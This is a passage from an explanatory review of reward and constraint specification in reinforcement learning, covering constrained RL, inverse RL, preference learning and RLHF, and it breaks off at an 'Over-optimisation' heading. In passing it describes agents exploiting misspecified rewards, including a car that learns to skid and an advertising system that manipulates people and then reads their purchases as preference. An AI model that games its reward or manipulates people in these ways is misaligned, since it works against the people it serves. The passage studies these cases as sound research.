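None of the 343 combinations of weights worked, though a finer grid might have found some that did. Roy and colleagues accept that an expert or a cleverer search could reduce the effort. But each new rule multiplies the number of combinations by seven, and each combination requires a full training run.

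### Thresholds that a person can understand

Thresholds can be hard to choose as well. Roy and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which researchers first had to train an agent without constraints, just to learn what range of costs was normal. Their own solution is to allow only indicator costs, which equal 1 when the agent shows a particular behaviour and 0 otherwise, like the costs in Safety Gym. The expected cost is then a probability multiplied by a constant:

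$$J_c(\pi)=\bigl(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^T\bigr)\times\Pr(\text{the behaviour occurs})$$

The probability is taken over steps drawn from the agent's experience, with later steps weighted less if γ is below 1. Dividing both sides of the constraint J_c(π) ≤ d by the sum in brackets turns the threshold into a rate between 0 and 1. A designer can then write "in lava at most 1 per cent of the time" without a trial run.

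The designer can also easily reverse an indicator cost, to require a behaviour instead of forbidding it, by replacing c with 1 − c. With ordinary rewards, turning a penalty into a bonus can unintentionally change the length of the episode, because an agent that receives a bonus on every step may prolong the episode to collect more, while one that receives a penalty on every step may try to end it early.

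Roy and colleagues then trained agents with multipliers, using five constraints in the same arena. The agent met each constraint and did the task when they imposed one at a time, but when they imposed all five together, it met them all and failed completely at the task. It had settled on a trivial behaviour that it could hardly change without breaking a constraint. When they added a sixth constraint, that the agent must reach its goal in 99 per cent of episodes, the agent satisfied the other five and did the task. It learned faster when they also used the new constraint's multiplier to raise the weight of the ordinary reward.

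In another test, Roy and colleagues set an impossible limit, requiring the agent never to touch the ground, and replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. The multiplier kept growing while the limit was impossible, and the agent's performance collapsed. Rescaling the multipliers so that they and the reward's weight always add to one prevented the collapse. The same problem could arise in the car example if the car had to drive every day and an operator set the limit at 0.005 collisions a day, because even careful driving averages 0.01.

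The comparison between weights and thresholds in these experiments is not entirely fair. The agents with five constraints trained for 10 million steps, while each agent in the grid search trained for 3 million. The successful ones also had an extra constraint to help them. However, the search over three weights used about a billion steps in total and found nothing. In a larger and more realistic game world, an agent with four constraints and the success constraint did the task and obeyed the rules, although training took up to 50 million steps.

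Roy's doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), goes further and recommends constraints as the default way to specify a task. This default has no drawback for a task with only one objective, because a constrained problem with no constraints is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Roy accepts that training takes longer and that indicator costs restrict what a designer can express, but argues that designers save more time by not having to redesign the reward repeatedly. That is plausible, though the experiments count training runs rather than the hours designers work.

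### Does a constraint only move the problem?

Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that their proposal, constrained reinforcement learning, is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". The alignment problem is the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends. Under constrained reinforcement learning, somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it could make an agent unsafe just as a mistake in the reward could.

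They reply that constraints are compatible with learning from people, because the techniques that learn a reward function from human data can also learn a cost function. They also conjecture that dividing a specification into things to do and things not to do helps, because the learning algorithm has fewer possibilities to search and a rule such as "do not hit people" may carry over from one task to another.

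This is a good defence of constraints as a format but a weak defence of writing them by hand, because the proposed answer to a badly written cost function is to learn one instead. Ray and colleagues themselves note that cost functions can express a vast range of requirements, for the same reason that reward functions can. Designers can therefore make the same mistakes with both. If a designer forgets to assign a cost to something, the agent can do it freely. If the designer measures a substitute, such as contact force instead of injury, the agent may keep the substitute low and still hurt somebody.

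Weights can also be needed in the cost function. In their Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues put all safety requirements into a single cost, so touching a fragile vase counts as much as running into a moving object. A designer who considers one worse than the other has to specify how much worse. Suppose the delivery car's cost is 1 for a collision and 0.05 for each second that it drives too close to a cyclist, with a limit of 1 per day. Twenty seconds of close driving then count as much as one collision, and a car that always keeps its distance is allowed one collision a day.

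The designer can avoid this by giving each kind of harm its own limit. But each new limit adds a requirement that the agent must satisfy along with the others, and Roy and colleagues' agents got stuck trying to do this until they had a success constraint.

### Why cost functions and thresholds are hard to write

One reason researchers give for learning constraints from people instead of writing them by hand is that many constraints are common sense. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a human driver asked to get somewhere as quickly as possible. The driver understands that this does not include breaking traffic rules or endangering people on the pavement, because the driver and the person asking share many unspoken rules. A reinforcement learning agent that receives only a reward for short travel times has none of these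 rules, and its designer may not think to write them down, since people rarely have to.

Anwar and colleagues add that the main task is often easy to express as a simple reward, so most of the difficulty lies in specifying what the agent must not do. That isn't always true. In Booth and colleagues' study, about half the participants failed to write a correct reward for a very simple task about food and water, which had no forbidden behaviour.

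Another reason is that the right limit can depend on the situation. Liu and colleagues use the example of merging on a highway. In good weather and slow, dense traffic, a car can leave a fairly small gap to the next one, but in bad weather and fast, sparse traffic it needs a larger gap. Part of this is simple physics. With a reaction time t, a car travelling at speed v needs a distance of about

$$v\,t+\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

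to stop, where μ measures the grip of the tyres and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a reaction time of one second, a car at 30 km/h on a dry road (μ = 0.7) needs about 13 metres. At 100 km/h on a wet road (μ = 0.4), it needs about 126 metres. A designer who writes a single fixed distance will make the car either dangerous in the rain or unable to merge in a traffic jam.

However, a limit that depends on the situation may still be possible to write. The formula above accounts for speed and grip in one line. It doesn't cover how small a gap other drivers will tolerate, or when waiting for a larger one becomes dangerous. There may be no textbook formula for those questions, and the best available evidence may be what experienced drivers do.

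Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, give a more general reason. To write a complete cost function, a designer has to anticipate every possible unsafe behaviour. They cite Chou and colleagues on the difficulty of programming all possible constraints one by one. Learning the constraints does not automatically solve this problem. Chou, Berenson and Ozay's method, in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), divides the space of possible situations into a grid and works out which cells are unsafe. They call the grid the method's largest shortcoming because it scales badly as constraints involve more variables. With ten intervals per variable, three variables give 1,000 cells and six give a million.

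Sometimes a person can describe a failure but not the conditions that lead to it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy et al., 2025) mentions an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it. A penalty for flipping is easy to write because a tilt sensor can detect a flip, but a function that recognises dangerous terrain in advance is much harder, since the danger might depend on a combination of slope, speed, load and loose ground. In a good simulator, an agent could flip over many times and learn to avoid such terrain from the simple penalty. The harder function matters most when the vehicle has to learn in the real world, where each failure is expensive.

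The threshold, or budget, can be unknown too. A passenger may be able to judge whether a trip was safe but not how many near misses a month are acceptable. Low and Kumar therefore use only one label for each trajectory, safe or unsafe, and learn the rest. A person still has to choose the minimum proportion of trajectories that must be safe. Low and Kumar set it at 90 per cent because requiring 100 per cent would make the agent extremely cautious.

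Roy doubts that any format will remove these difficulties. Some rules, such as being on time, can be broken for a good reason, while others, such as not killing anybody, should not be. Societies make exceptions even to important rules, such as when they take somebody's land to build a bridge that millions will use, and an agent would need to know a lot about human values to recognise such cases. Some aims, such as playing a game in an entertaining way, have no direct measure. People also change their minds about what they want. These problems apply to costs and thresholds as much as to rewards.

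### Is there evidence that people write constraints badly?

The claim that constraints are hard to write by hand appears mostly in the introductions of papers, as a reason for learning them. Anwar and colleagues support it with the example of the human driver, and Low and Kumar cite Anwar and colleagues for it. Qadri and colleagues argue by analogy with the difficulty of designing rewards, citing *Inverse Reward Design*. The argument is reasonable, but repeating the claim in later introductions does not add support for it.

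The experiments often use constraints that anybody could write in one line. Anwar and colleagues tested their method on two simulated robots that earn reward for covering distance. Moving backwards is easier for these robots than moving forwards, so the constraint forbids every position with x < −3. The highway tasks in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) have limits on speed and on the distance between cars. The demonstrations come from artificial agents trained to obey those limits, not from human drivers with unspoken rules. Low and Kumar used a script containing the true rule to label each trajectory as safe or unsafe. None of these tests depends on common sense that a designer would struggle to put into words.

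Researchers have good reason to test methods this way, because to count how often an agent breaks a constraint, they have to know the constraint and write it into the scoring program. Anwar and colleagues say they assume the true constraints are known when they score violations, although the learning algorithm never receives them. A simple rule also makes errors easy to interpret. If the learned constraint forbids x < −1 instead of x < −3, we can see that it is too strict.

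These experiments test whether a method can recover a known rule from behaviour, which is worth knowing before anyone applies the method to an unknown rule. Because someone had already written the known rule, the experiments cannot show that it was hard to write.

People could score a method without a formula by watching the agent's behaviour and judging each case as acceptable or not. The labels that Low and Kumar use could come from people in this way. Human judgements would be slower and noisier than a script, and raters can miss things that do not show on video, but they would include some of the common sense that a one-line rule lacks.

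The grid search by Roy and colleagues is the most reliable measurement here, and it shows that good penalty weights can be rare when a task has several requirements. The search does not measure how well people write cost functions or choose thresholds, because the researchers chose the three rules and their limits themselves.

A direct test could follow the design of Booth and colleagues' study of rewards. One group would write a single reward for a task and its safety requirements, and another would write a reward for the task alone, plus costs and thresholds for the safety requirements. The experimenters would train agents on both and check their behaviour in situations the participants had not seen. The most common mistake in that study, forgetting that rewards add up, could also occur with costs if people give small costs to slightly dangerous states. Indicator costs with limits on rates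 might prevent it, because the designer thinks directly about how often something may happen. Neither format would help a participant who forgot a requirement altogether, such as avoiding cyclists.

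## Why infer a specification from human behaviour?

People who cannot write down what they want from a driverless car may still be good drivers, and the way they drive is evidence of what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Researchers have since inferred goals from less obvious evidence, such as a badly written reward or the condition in which people leave a room. These methods all rely on assumptions about how behaviour relates to goals, and some of those assumptions are doubtful.

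### Showing a trade-off instead of writing it

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs may be hard to write down. The paper's algorithm instead takes recordings of an expert and looks for a reward that the expert could be maximising. The reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer already knows, so the demonstrations only have to supply the weights.

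For example, the participants who wrote faulty rewards in Booth and colleagues' study could presumably have easily shown the agent what to do, which was to drink when thirsty and otherwise go to the food.

Demonstrations help only if the designer has listed the right features. If drivers leave extra room when passing cyclists but the list has no feature for cyclists, the algorithm has to fit that behaviour using other features, and may infer that drivers prefer the middle of the road.

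People can sometimes judge a task that they cannot perform. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a well-executed backflip, which many people can recognise but few could define. Relying on their judgement assumes that they can see what matters, but contact force, for example, does not show on video.

### Why not just copy the behaviour?

If recordings of good behaviour are available, an agent could imitate them. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits a policy to the recorded actions. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) describes two drawbacks. Small errors take the agent into states that the recordings do not cover, where it makes larger errors. The agent also generally cannot do better than the expert it imitates.

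A reward function is also a more compact description of a task than a policy. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares with one destination, a policy specifies a move for each of 10,000 squares, while a reward function specifies only the destination. If somebody builds a wall across the grid, many of the policy's moves become wrong, but the reward function still describes the task. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* reports that researchers often consider the reward function the most succinct description of a task.

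The argument about new environments assumes that the learned reward is the one the person actually has. Suppose that driving fast on a certain road ends in a skid one time in ten, and that driving slowly is worth 0.5 points. Reward A gives 1 point for a fast arrival and −1 for a skid. Reward B gives nothing for a fast arrival and 8 points for a skid. The expected rewards are:

| | Fast, dry town (10% skids) | Fast, wet town (50% skids) | Slow, either town |
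|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward A** | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Reward B** | 0.8 | 4 | 0.5 |

Both rewards explain fast driving in the dry town equally well. If the learner infers B and the operator moves the car to the wet town, the car will drive fast in order to skid.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this problem is general. Under two of the three standard models of human choice, behaviour identifies the reward well enough for use in the environment where it was observed, but under all three, the inferred reward may lead to bad behaviour if the environment's dynamics or the discount factor change. Demonstrations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. In the example, a single observation of the same driver slowing down in the wet town would rule out reward B.

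### Limits that nobody wrote down

Hugessen and colleagues are interested in replacing existing control systems, such as those that run power networks. Automatic controllers and human operators run these networks together, perhaps inefficiently, but they keep within limits. Some of these limits may exist only in the operators' habits and have no obvious formula. Records of past operation therefore contain safety information that the designer of a new system lacks.

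An agent that imitated the operators would copy their inefficiency as well as their caution. Reinforcement learning from the records could improve on their performance, but it cannot ensure that the agent respects the limits unless somebody has supplied the constraint or marked the violations. Hugessen and colleagues therefore want to infer only the limits from the records and have the agent learn the task from a reward.

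The power network example serves only as motivation, since the experiments use simulated benchmark tasks. The argument also assumes that operators avoided a state because it was unsafe. If a line never carried more than 80 per cent of its capacity, operators may have considered a higher load dangerous, or demand may never have been high enough.

### A written reward as evidence

An agent can also use inference to work out how unsure it should be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which the agent starts from the designer's written reward and infers which other rewards the designer might have meant.

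In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test environment has no lava, so she does not think about it. Out in the world, a robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through lava. The paper assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\bigl(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\bigr]\bigr)$$

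Here w̃ stands for the weights Alice wrote, w\* for the weights she really wants, and M̃ for her test environment. The path ξ is one the robot would take there under w̃, φ(ξ) is the sum of the features along it, and β measures how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w\* given w̃ and M̃. No path in the test environment crosses lava, so the weight on lava has no effect on the formula, and what Alice wrote is equally compatible with a large penalty and with none.

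This uncertainty alone does not make the robot cautious. Suppose the robot can take ten steps over dirt or a shortcut of five dirt steps and one lava step. Each dirt step scores −1, and the lava step is equally likely to score −20, 0 or 20. The dirt route scores −10. The shortcut scores −25, −5 or 15, which averages −5, so a robot that maximises the average takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot planning for the average ignores the uncertainty, and their robot instead picks the route with the best worst case. Here it stays on the dirt, because the shortcut could score −25.

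In simulations where lava covered 5 per cent of the test map and none of the training map, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It also did so in a harder version, where no feature marked lava and the robot had only 50 noisy sensor values for each square. All methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

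The experiments had no human designers, so they do not show whether people's mistakes fit the formula. Another drawback is that planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold in the paper's example.

### What an unbroken vase implies

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people easily forget to specify what a robot should leave alone, because their surroundings already satisfy those preferences. The state of a room that people use partly reflects what they want. If a vase in the middle of the floor is intact, they have probably been walking round it. The method infers preferences from this kind of evidence, without a demonstration or a carefully written reward.

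The method looks for the reward parameters θ that make the present state s₀ most probable, adding up over every past that could have led to it:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts ending in }s_0}p(\text{past}\mid\theta)$$

We can do this by hand for a simple case. Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, and there are two equally short paths, one of them through the vase. If she did not care about vases, she would choose a path at random, and the vase would survive all five crossings with probability 1/32. If she did care, it would certainly survive. The intact vase favours the explanation that she cares by 32 to 1. But if neither path touched the vase, it would survive whether or not she cared, so its survival would not be evidence either way.

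Shah and colleagues found this pattern in their small simulated rooms. A robot told only to reach a door avoided the vase in the middle of the room, but it broke a vase that was on its own route and far from Alice's. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it considered more routes she might have taken, including some past that vase, and left the vase intact.

Two rival methods, which penalise changes to the room, protected both vases. They did worse where Alice wanted something to change. In one room, a toy train needs a new battery to keep running, but the written reward mentions only the door. Shah and colleagues' robot inferred from the running train and a missing battery that Alice wanted the train to run, so it delivered the next battery. The rival methods treated that delivery as an unwanted side effect.

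The robot had an exact model of how each room worked and used hand-coded features, such as the number of broken vases. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both the model and the features with learned ones, and reproduced skills in a physics simulator from a single state. Another limitation, which is harder to remove, is that this method would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, even though they do, because it is not there as a result of their actions.

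### Goals and mistakes can look the same

To do better than its teacher, an agent has to distinguish the teacher's goals from the teacher's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an agent cannot do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward into a policy, so it contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

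Take a driver who regularly speeds on the way home. At least three pairs fit:

| What the driver wants (R) | How the driver plans (p) |
|---|---|
| To be home early, even at some risk | Rationally |
| To be safe, even if it takes longer | Underestimates the risk |
| The exact opposite of the first driver | Always picks the worst action for the goal |

Any reward fits any policy, given a suitable planner. More observation does not help, because the theorem holds even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

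When several explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can generate the person's policy by applying the planner to the reward, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy, implying that the person wants nothing. Another gives 1 point for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, implying that the person never makes a mistake. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a few characters to the program, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

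The proofs require a programming language that can briefly express operations like reversing a sign. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the pair most people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include the strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a reasonable planner would have to include that difference.

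IRL may still work, but a successful method relies on an assumption about people that does not come from observing their behaviour, usually that they are roughly rational.

### When the model of people is slightly wrong

The most common version of that assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which holds that people choose better actions more often but not always:

$$P(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\bigl(\beta\,Q^*(s,a)\bigr)$$

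Q\*(s,a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. With β at 1, a person takes a route that is 2 points better about seven times as often as the alternative, and a higher β means fewer mistakes.

People often make systematic mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and tried to infer their rewards from their behaviour. Biased behaviour was sometimes even more informative than rational behaviour, if the learner knew the bias. Treating everybody as Boltzmann-rational harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one case, a short-sighted person went to a nearby reward because a better one was too far away to see, and the learner concluded that the nearby reward could not be much worse than the distant one.

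*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how wrong the model of human behaviour can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. A wrong value of β does no harm. But if the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, the distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider a very large error. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about how the environment works.

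The result on discounting follows from the shaping formula described earlier. A shaping reward built from a potential Φ cancels out only for one discount factor γ. With a slightly different γ, a small fraction of it remains, and since Φ can be as large as we like, that remainder can outweigh everything else in the reward. This is a problem because nobody knows people's discount factors exactly, estimates vary widely, and there is good evidence that people do not discount by a constant factor at all.

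These are worst cases, and a person whose reward contains an enormous hidden potential would be unusual. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such rewards in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is not one of them.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also constructed a worst case, in which a person deviates very slightly from the model, at exactly the recorded actions, and the inferred reward is badly wrong. But they proved that under certain conditions the average error has a limit:

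$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\bigr]$$

The left side is the squared difference between the inferred and the true reward parameters. D_KL measures how far the person's behaviour π\* is from the model's prediction π̃, and c is a positive constant that depends on the task. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the limit. Hong and colleagues also ran experiments with simulated biases and with recordings of real people, in which small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

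One condition is that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. Another is, roughly, that if raising the reward for chocolate makes somebody choose vanilla less often, raising it further never makes them choose vanilla more often. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition. Skalse and Abate add that rewards with similar parameters can favour completely different behaviour. For example, rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 per trip are numerically close, but the first keeps the car driving and the second keeps it parked.

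So better models of people may well lead to better rewards in ordinary tasks. But a designer who needs a guarantee would have to show that the conditions hold for their task.

### Common practice need not be right

Even a perfect model of human choice would only recover what people want when they act, which may differ from how they want a machine to act. A driver may believe that nobody should read messages at the wheel and still glance at the phone. A learner that treats recordings of this driver as good driving will infer that glancing is harmless, or acceptable in small amounts, even though the driver would teach a teenager a stricter rule.

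Habits that a whole group shares can be wrong too. A common rule is to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which is 56 metres at 100 km/h. If most of the recorded drivers stay one second behind, the learner will infer a minimum gap of 28 metres, and more recordings of the same drivers will only make it more confident. People may also stay cautious after the reason for caution is gone. For example, operators may keep the load on a power line well below its capacity because of a fault that an engineer repaired years ago.

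Armstrong and Mindermann connect their theorem to David Hume's argument that no description of what is implies what ought to be without a further assumption. They also mention that a system can change the behaviour it learns from. For example, an advertising program might manipulate people into buying a product and then infer from the sales that they really like it.

### What designers still choose

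Learning a specification from people leaves the designer with a number of choices, which the two methods about lava and vases illustrate:

| Choice | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Terrain types or raw sensor values | Broken vases, door positions and others, coded by hand |
| Form of the reward | Weighted sum | Weighted sum |
| Prior, meaning which rewards are likely before any evidence | A distribution over the weights | A Gaussian distribution over the weights |
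| Assumed rationality | The designer is nearly optimal, to a degree β | Alice is noisily rational and has acted for T steps |
| Whose behaviour counts | The person who wrote the reward | Whoever has been using the room |

Some of these choices strongly affect what the robot learns. When Shah and colleagues assumed that Alice had been in the room for longer than she had, the robot still learned what to avoid but got worse at learning which tasks she wanted done. Two apples in a basket suggest that Alice is interested in apples if she has had only a few steps to collect them, but that she is indifferent if she has had a hundred. The robot also has to combine the inferred reward with the written one, and the researchers tuned the weight between them, much as a designer tunes a penalty.

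The choice in the last row of the table is partly political. Recordings of drivers contain whatever mix of taxi drivers and commuters someone collected, and no decisions by pedestrians or by residents who would like less traffic.

### Adding assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inference is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would make inference possible.

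The way a person reaches a decision is one possible source of information about their goals. In one example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. If she called because she estimated from the cards that her chance of winning was high, she wants the money. If she called because Bob's confidence led her to think she would probably lose, she wants him to win. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning shows which goal she has. To apply this to a real person, someone would first have to work out which processes in the brain correspond to which steps in the reasoning.

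Another reply is to combine several kinds of evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of human feedback, including rewards, punishments and the initial state of a room, as choices that a person makes from a set of options, guided by the same underlying reward function, so a learner can use them together. A learner cannot tell from recordings alone whether the speeding driver likes risk or has poor judgement, but it might be able to if the driver also said afterwards that the speeding was a mistake.

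However, the learner would have to assume that what the driver says afterwards counts for more than what the driver does. Statements are also unreliable. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that people may not report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can influence the answer. Combining statements with actions helps most when the two are wrong for different reasons.

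The agent can also ask the designer for clarification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to be more useful than avoiding everything unfamiliar, and Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could report conflicts between the written reward and the inferred one. One question about lava would settle how the robot should treat it, even if many tests without lava could not. But the robot can only ask about lava if it recognises that the terrain is new, and the classifier in the lava experiment sometimes labelled lava as the target.

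## How is a reward model learned from people?

A reward model can be learned from people's demonstrations or from their judgements. The two methods use different algorithms, but both assume that the probability that a person chooses an option grows exponentially with its reward.

### From demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning has a trivial solution. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same total, so any demonstration is optimal. Abbeel and Ng avoided this problem by matching the expert's behaviour instead of trying to recover the true reward. If the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes and left turns, then an agent with the same average minutes and left turns earns the same reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. But many policies can have the same averages, and the method gave no reason to choose one over another.

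Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a reason. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's averages, they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preferences beyond those the averages require. It has the form

$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp\bigl(\theta^{\top}f(\tau)\bigr)}{Z(\theta)}$$

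Here f(τ) lists the feature totals along trajectory τ, θ contains the weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

To fit θ, the algorithm repeatedly compares the average features in the recordings with the averages the model predicts, and adjusts each weight by a multiple of the difference. Suppose two routes take equally long, one with 2 left turns and one with 6, and drivers choose the first on 90 per cent of trips, so they average 2.4 left turns. With a weight of zero, the model predicts an even split and an average of 4, so the algorithm lowers the weight. It stops at about −0.55 per turn, where the model also predicts that drivers choose the first route on 90 per cent of trips. A reward of zero is no longer a perfect explanation,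 because it implies that drivers choose at random.

The maximum entropy model differs slightly from the Boltzmann model described earlier, which applies the exponential to each action. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. A model that assigns probabilities at each junction gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each, while the maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

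They tested the method on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, its predictions shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for a rule that always picks the fastest route. The best rival IRL method reached 77.7 per cent, so most of the gain over the fastest-route rule came from learning the drivers' preferences, not from the choice of IRL method.

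The formula above is exact only when the outcome of every action is certain. Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation for other cases, and a later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles random outcomes properly. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular formulation of IRL. Even so, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that several rewards often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations or comparisons.

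### From comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns judgements about which of two attempts is better into scores. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of answers A and B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

This is the maximum entropy formula with only two trajectories to choose from. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

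Suppose raters prefer A to B 75 per cent of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, so e^(r_A − r_B) = 3, and the rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.10.

A training algorithm finds this difference by minimising a loss, which sums the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each recorded judgement:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{\text{comparisons}}\ln P(\text{preferred}\succ\text{rejected})$$

When three of four raters prefer A, the loss is 2.77 if the model scores both answers equally and 2.25 if it scores A higher by ln 3. If it scores A higher by 3, the loss rises to 3.19, because the model then assigns too low a probability to the choice of the rater who disagreed. In practice, a neural network produces the rewards, so training on each comparison also changes the scores of similar answers that nobody has rated.

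Adding a constant k to both rewards changes nothing, because e^k cancels:

$$\frac{e^{r_A+k}}{e^{r_A+k}+e^{r_B+k}}=\frac{e^{k}e^{r_A}}{e^{k}\bigl(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}\bigr)}=P(A\succ B)$$

Rewards of 1.10 and 0 therefore fit the judgements exactly as well as 101.10 and 100, or −3.90 and −5. The scores have no natural zero, so no one can tell from a score of 2 whether an answer is acceptable. For language models, the constant added to the scores can differ between prompts, because raters usually compare answers to the same prompt.

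Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not affect comparisons between clips of equal length, so these comparisons cannot determine the reward's zero point. This can matter in tasks whose length varies, because the constant can lead an agent to prolong an episode or cut it short, just as hand-written bonuses and penalties can.

### Learning a backflip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this approach up to neural networks. Three processes ran at the same time:

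1. The agent acted in its environment and learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output as its reward.
2. The system selected pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person chose the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them.
3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

The researchers assumed a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. They also made every episode the same length, since they had found that the agent can learn something about the task from the end of an episode.

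With 700 human comparisons per task, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than a similar agent trained on the real score. The human raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which made the reward denser.

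These tasks already had reward functions, so the researchers could measure success. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, a task that had no reward function. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time.

### Training a language model on the scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually means applying this method to language models. Developers first train a model on examples of good answers, then fit a reward model to comparisons between answers, and finally train the language model to maximise

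$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

Here r(x,y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the language model before this last stage. The second term is a penalty, with weight β, on how far the new policy π has moved from the old one. The best policy for this objective has a familiar form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\bigl(r(x,y)/\beta\bigr)$$

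If answer A's reward is again ln 3 higher than answer B's, and the old model was equally likely to give either, then with β at 1 the new model gives A three times as often as B, which matches the raters' preference. With β at 0.1, it gives A 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as often. The lower β turns a moderate preference among raters into near certainty in the trained model, and it amplifies a reward model error of the same size just as much.

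### Over-optimisation

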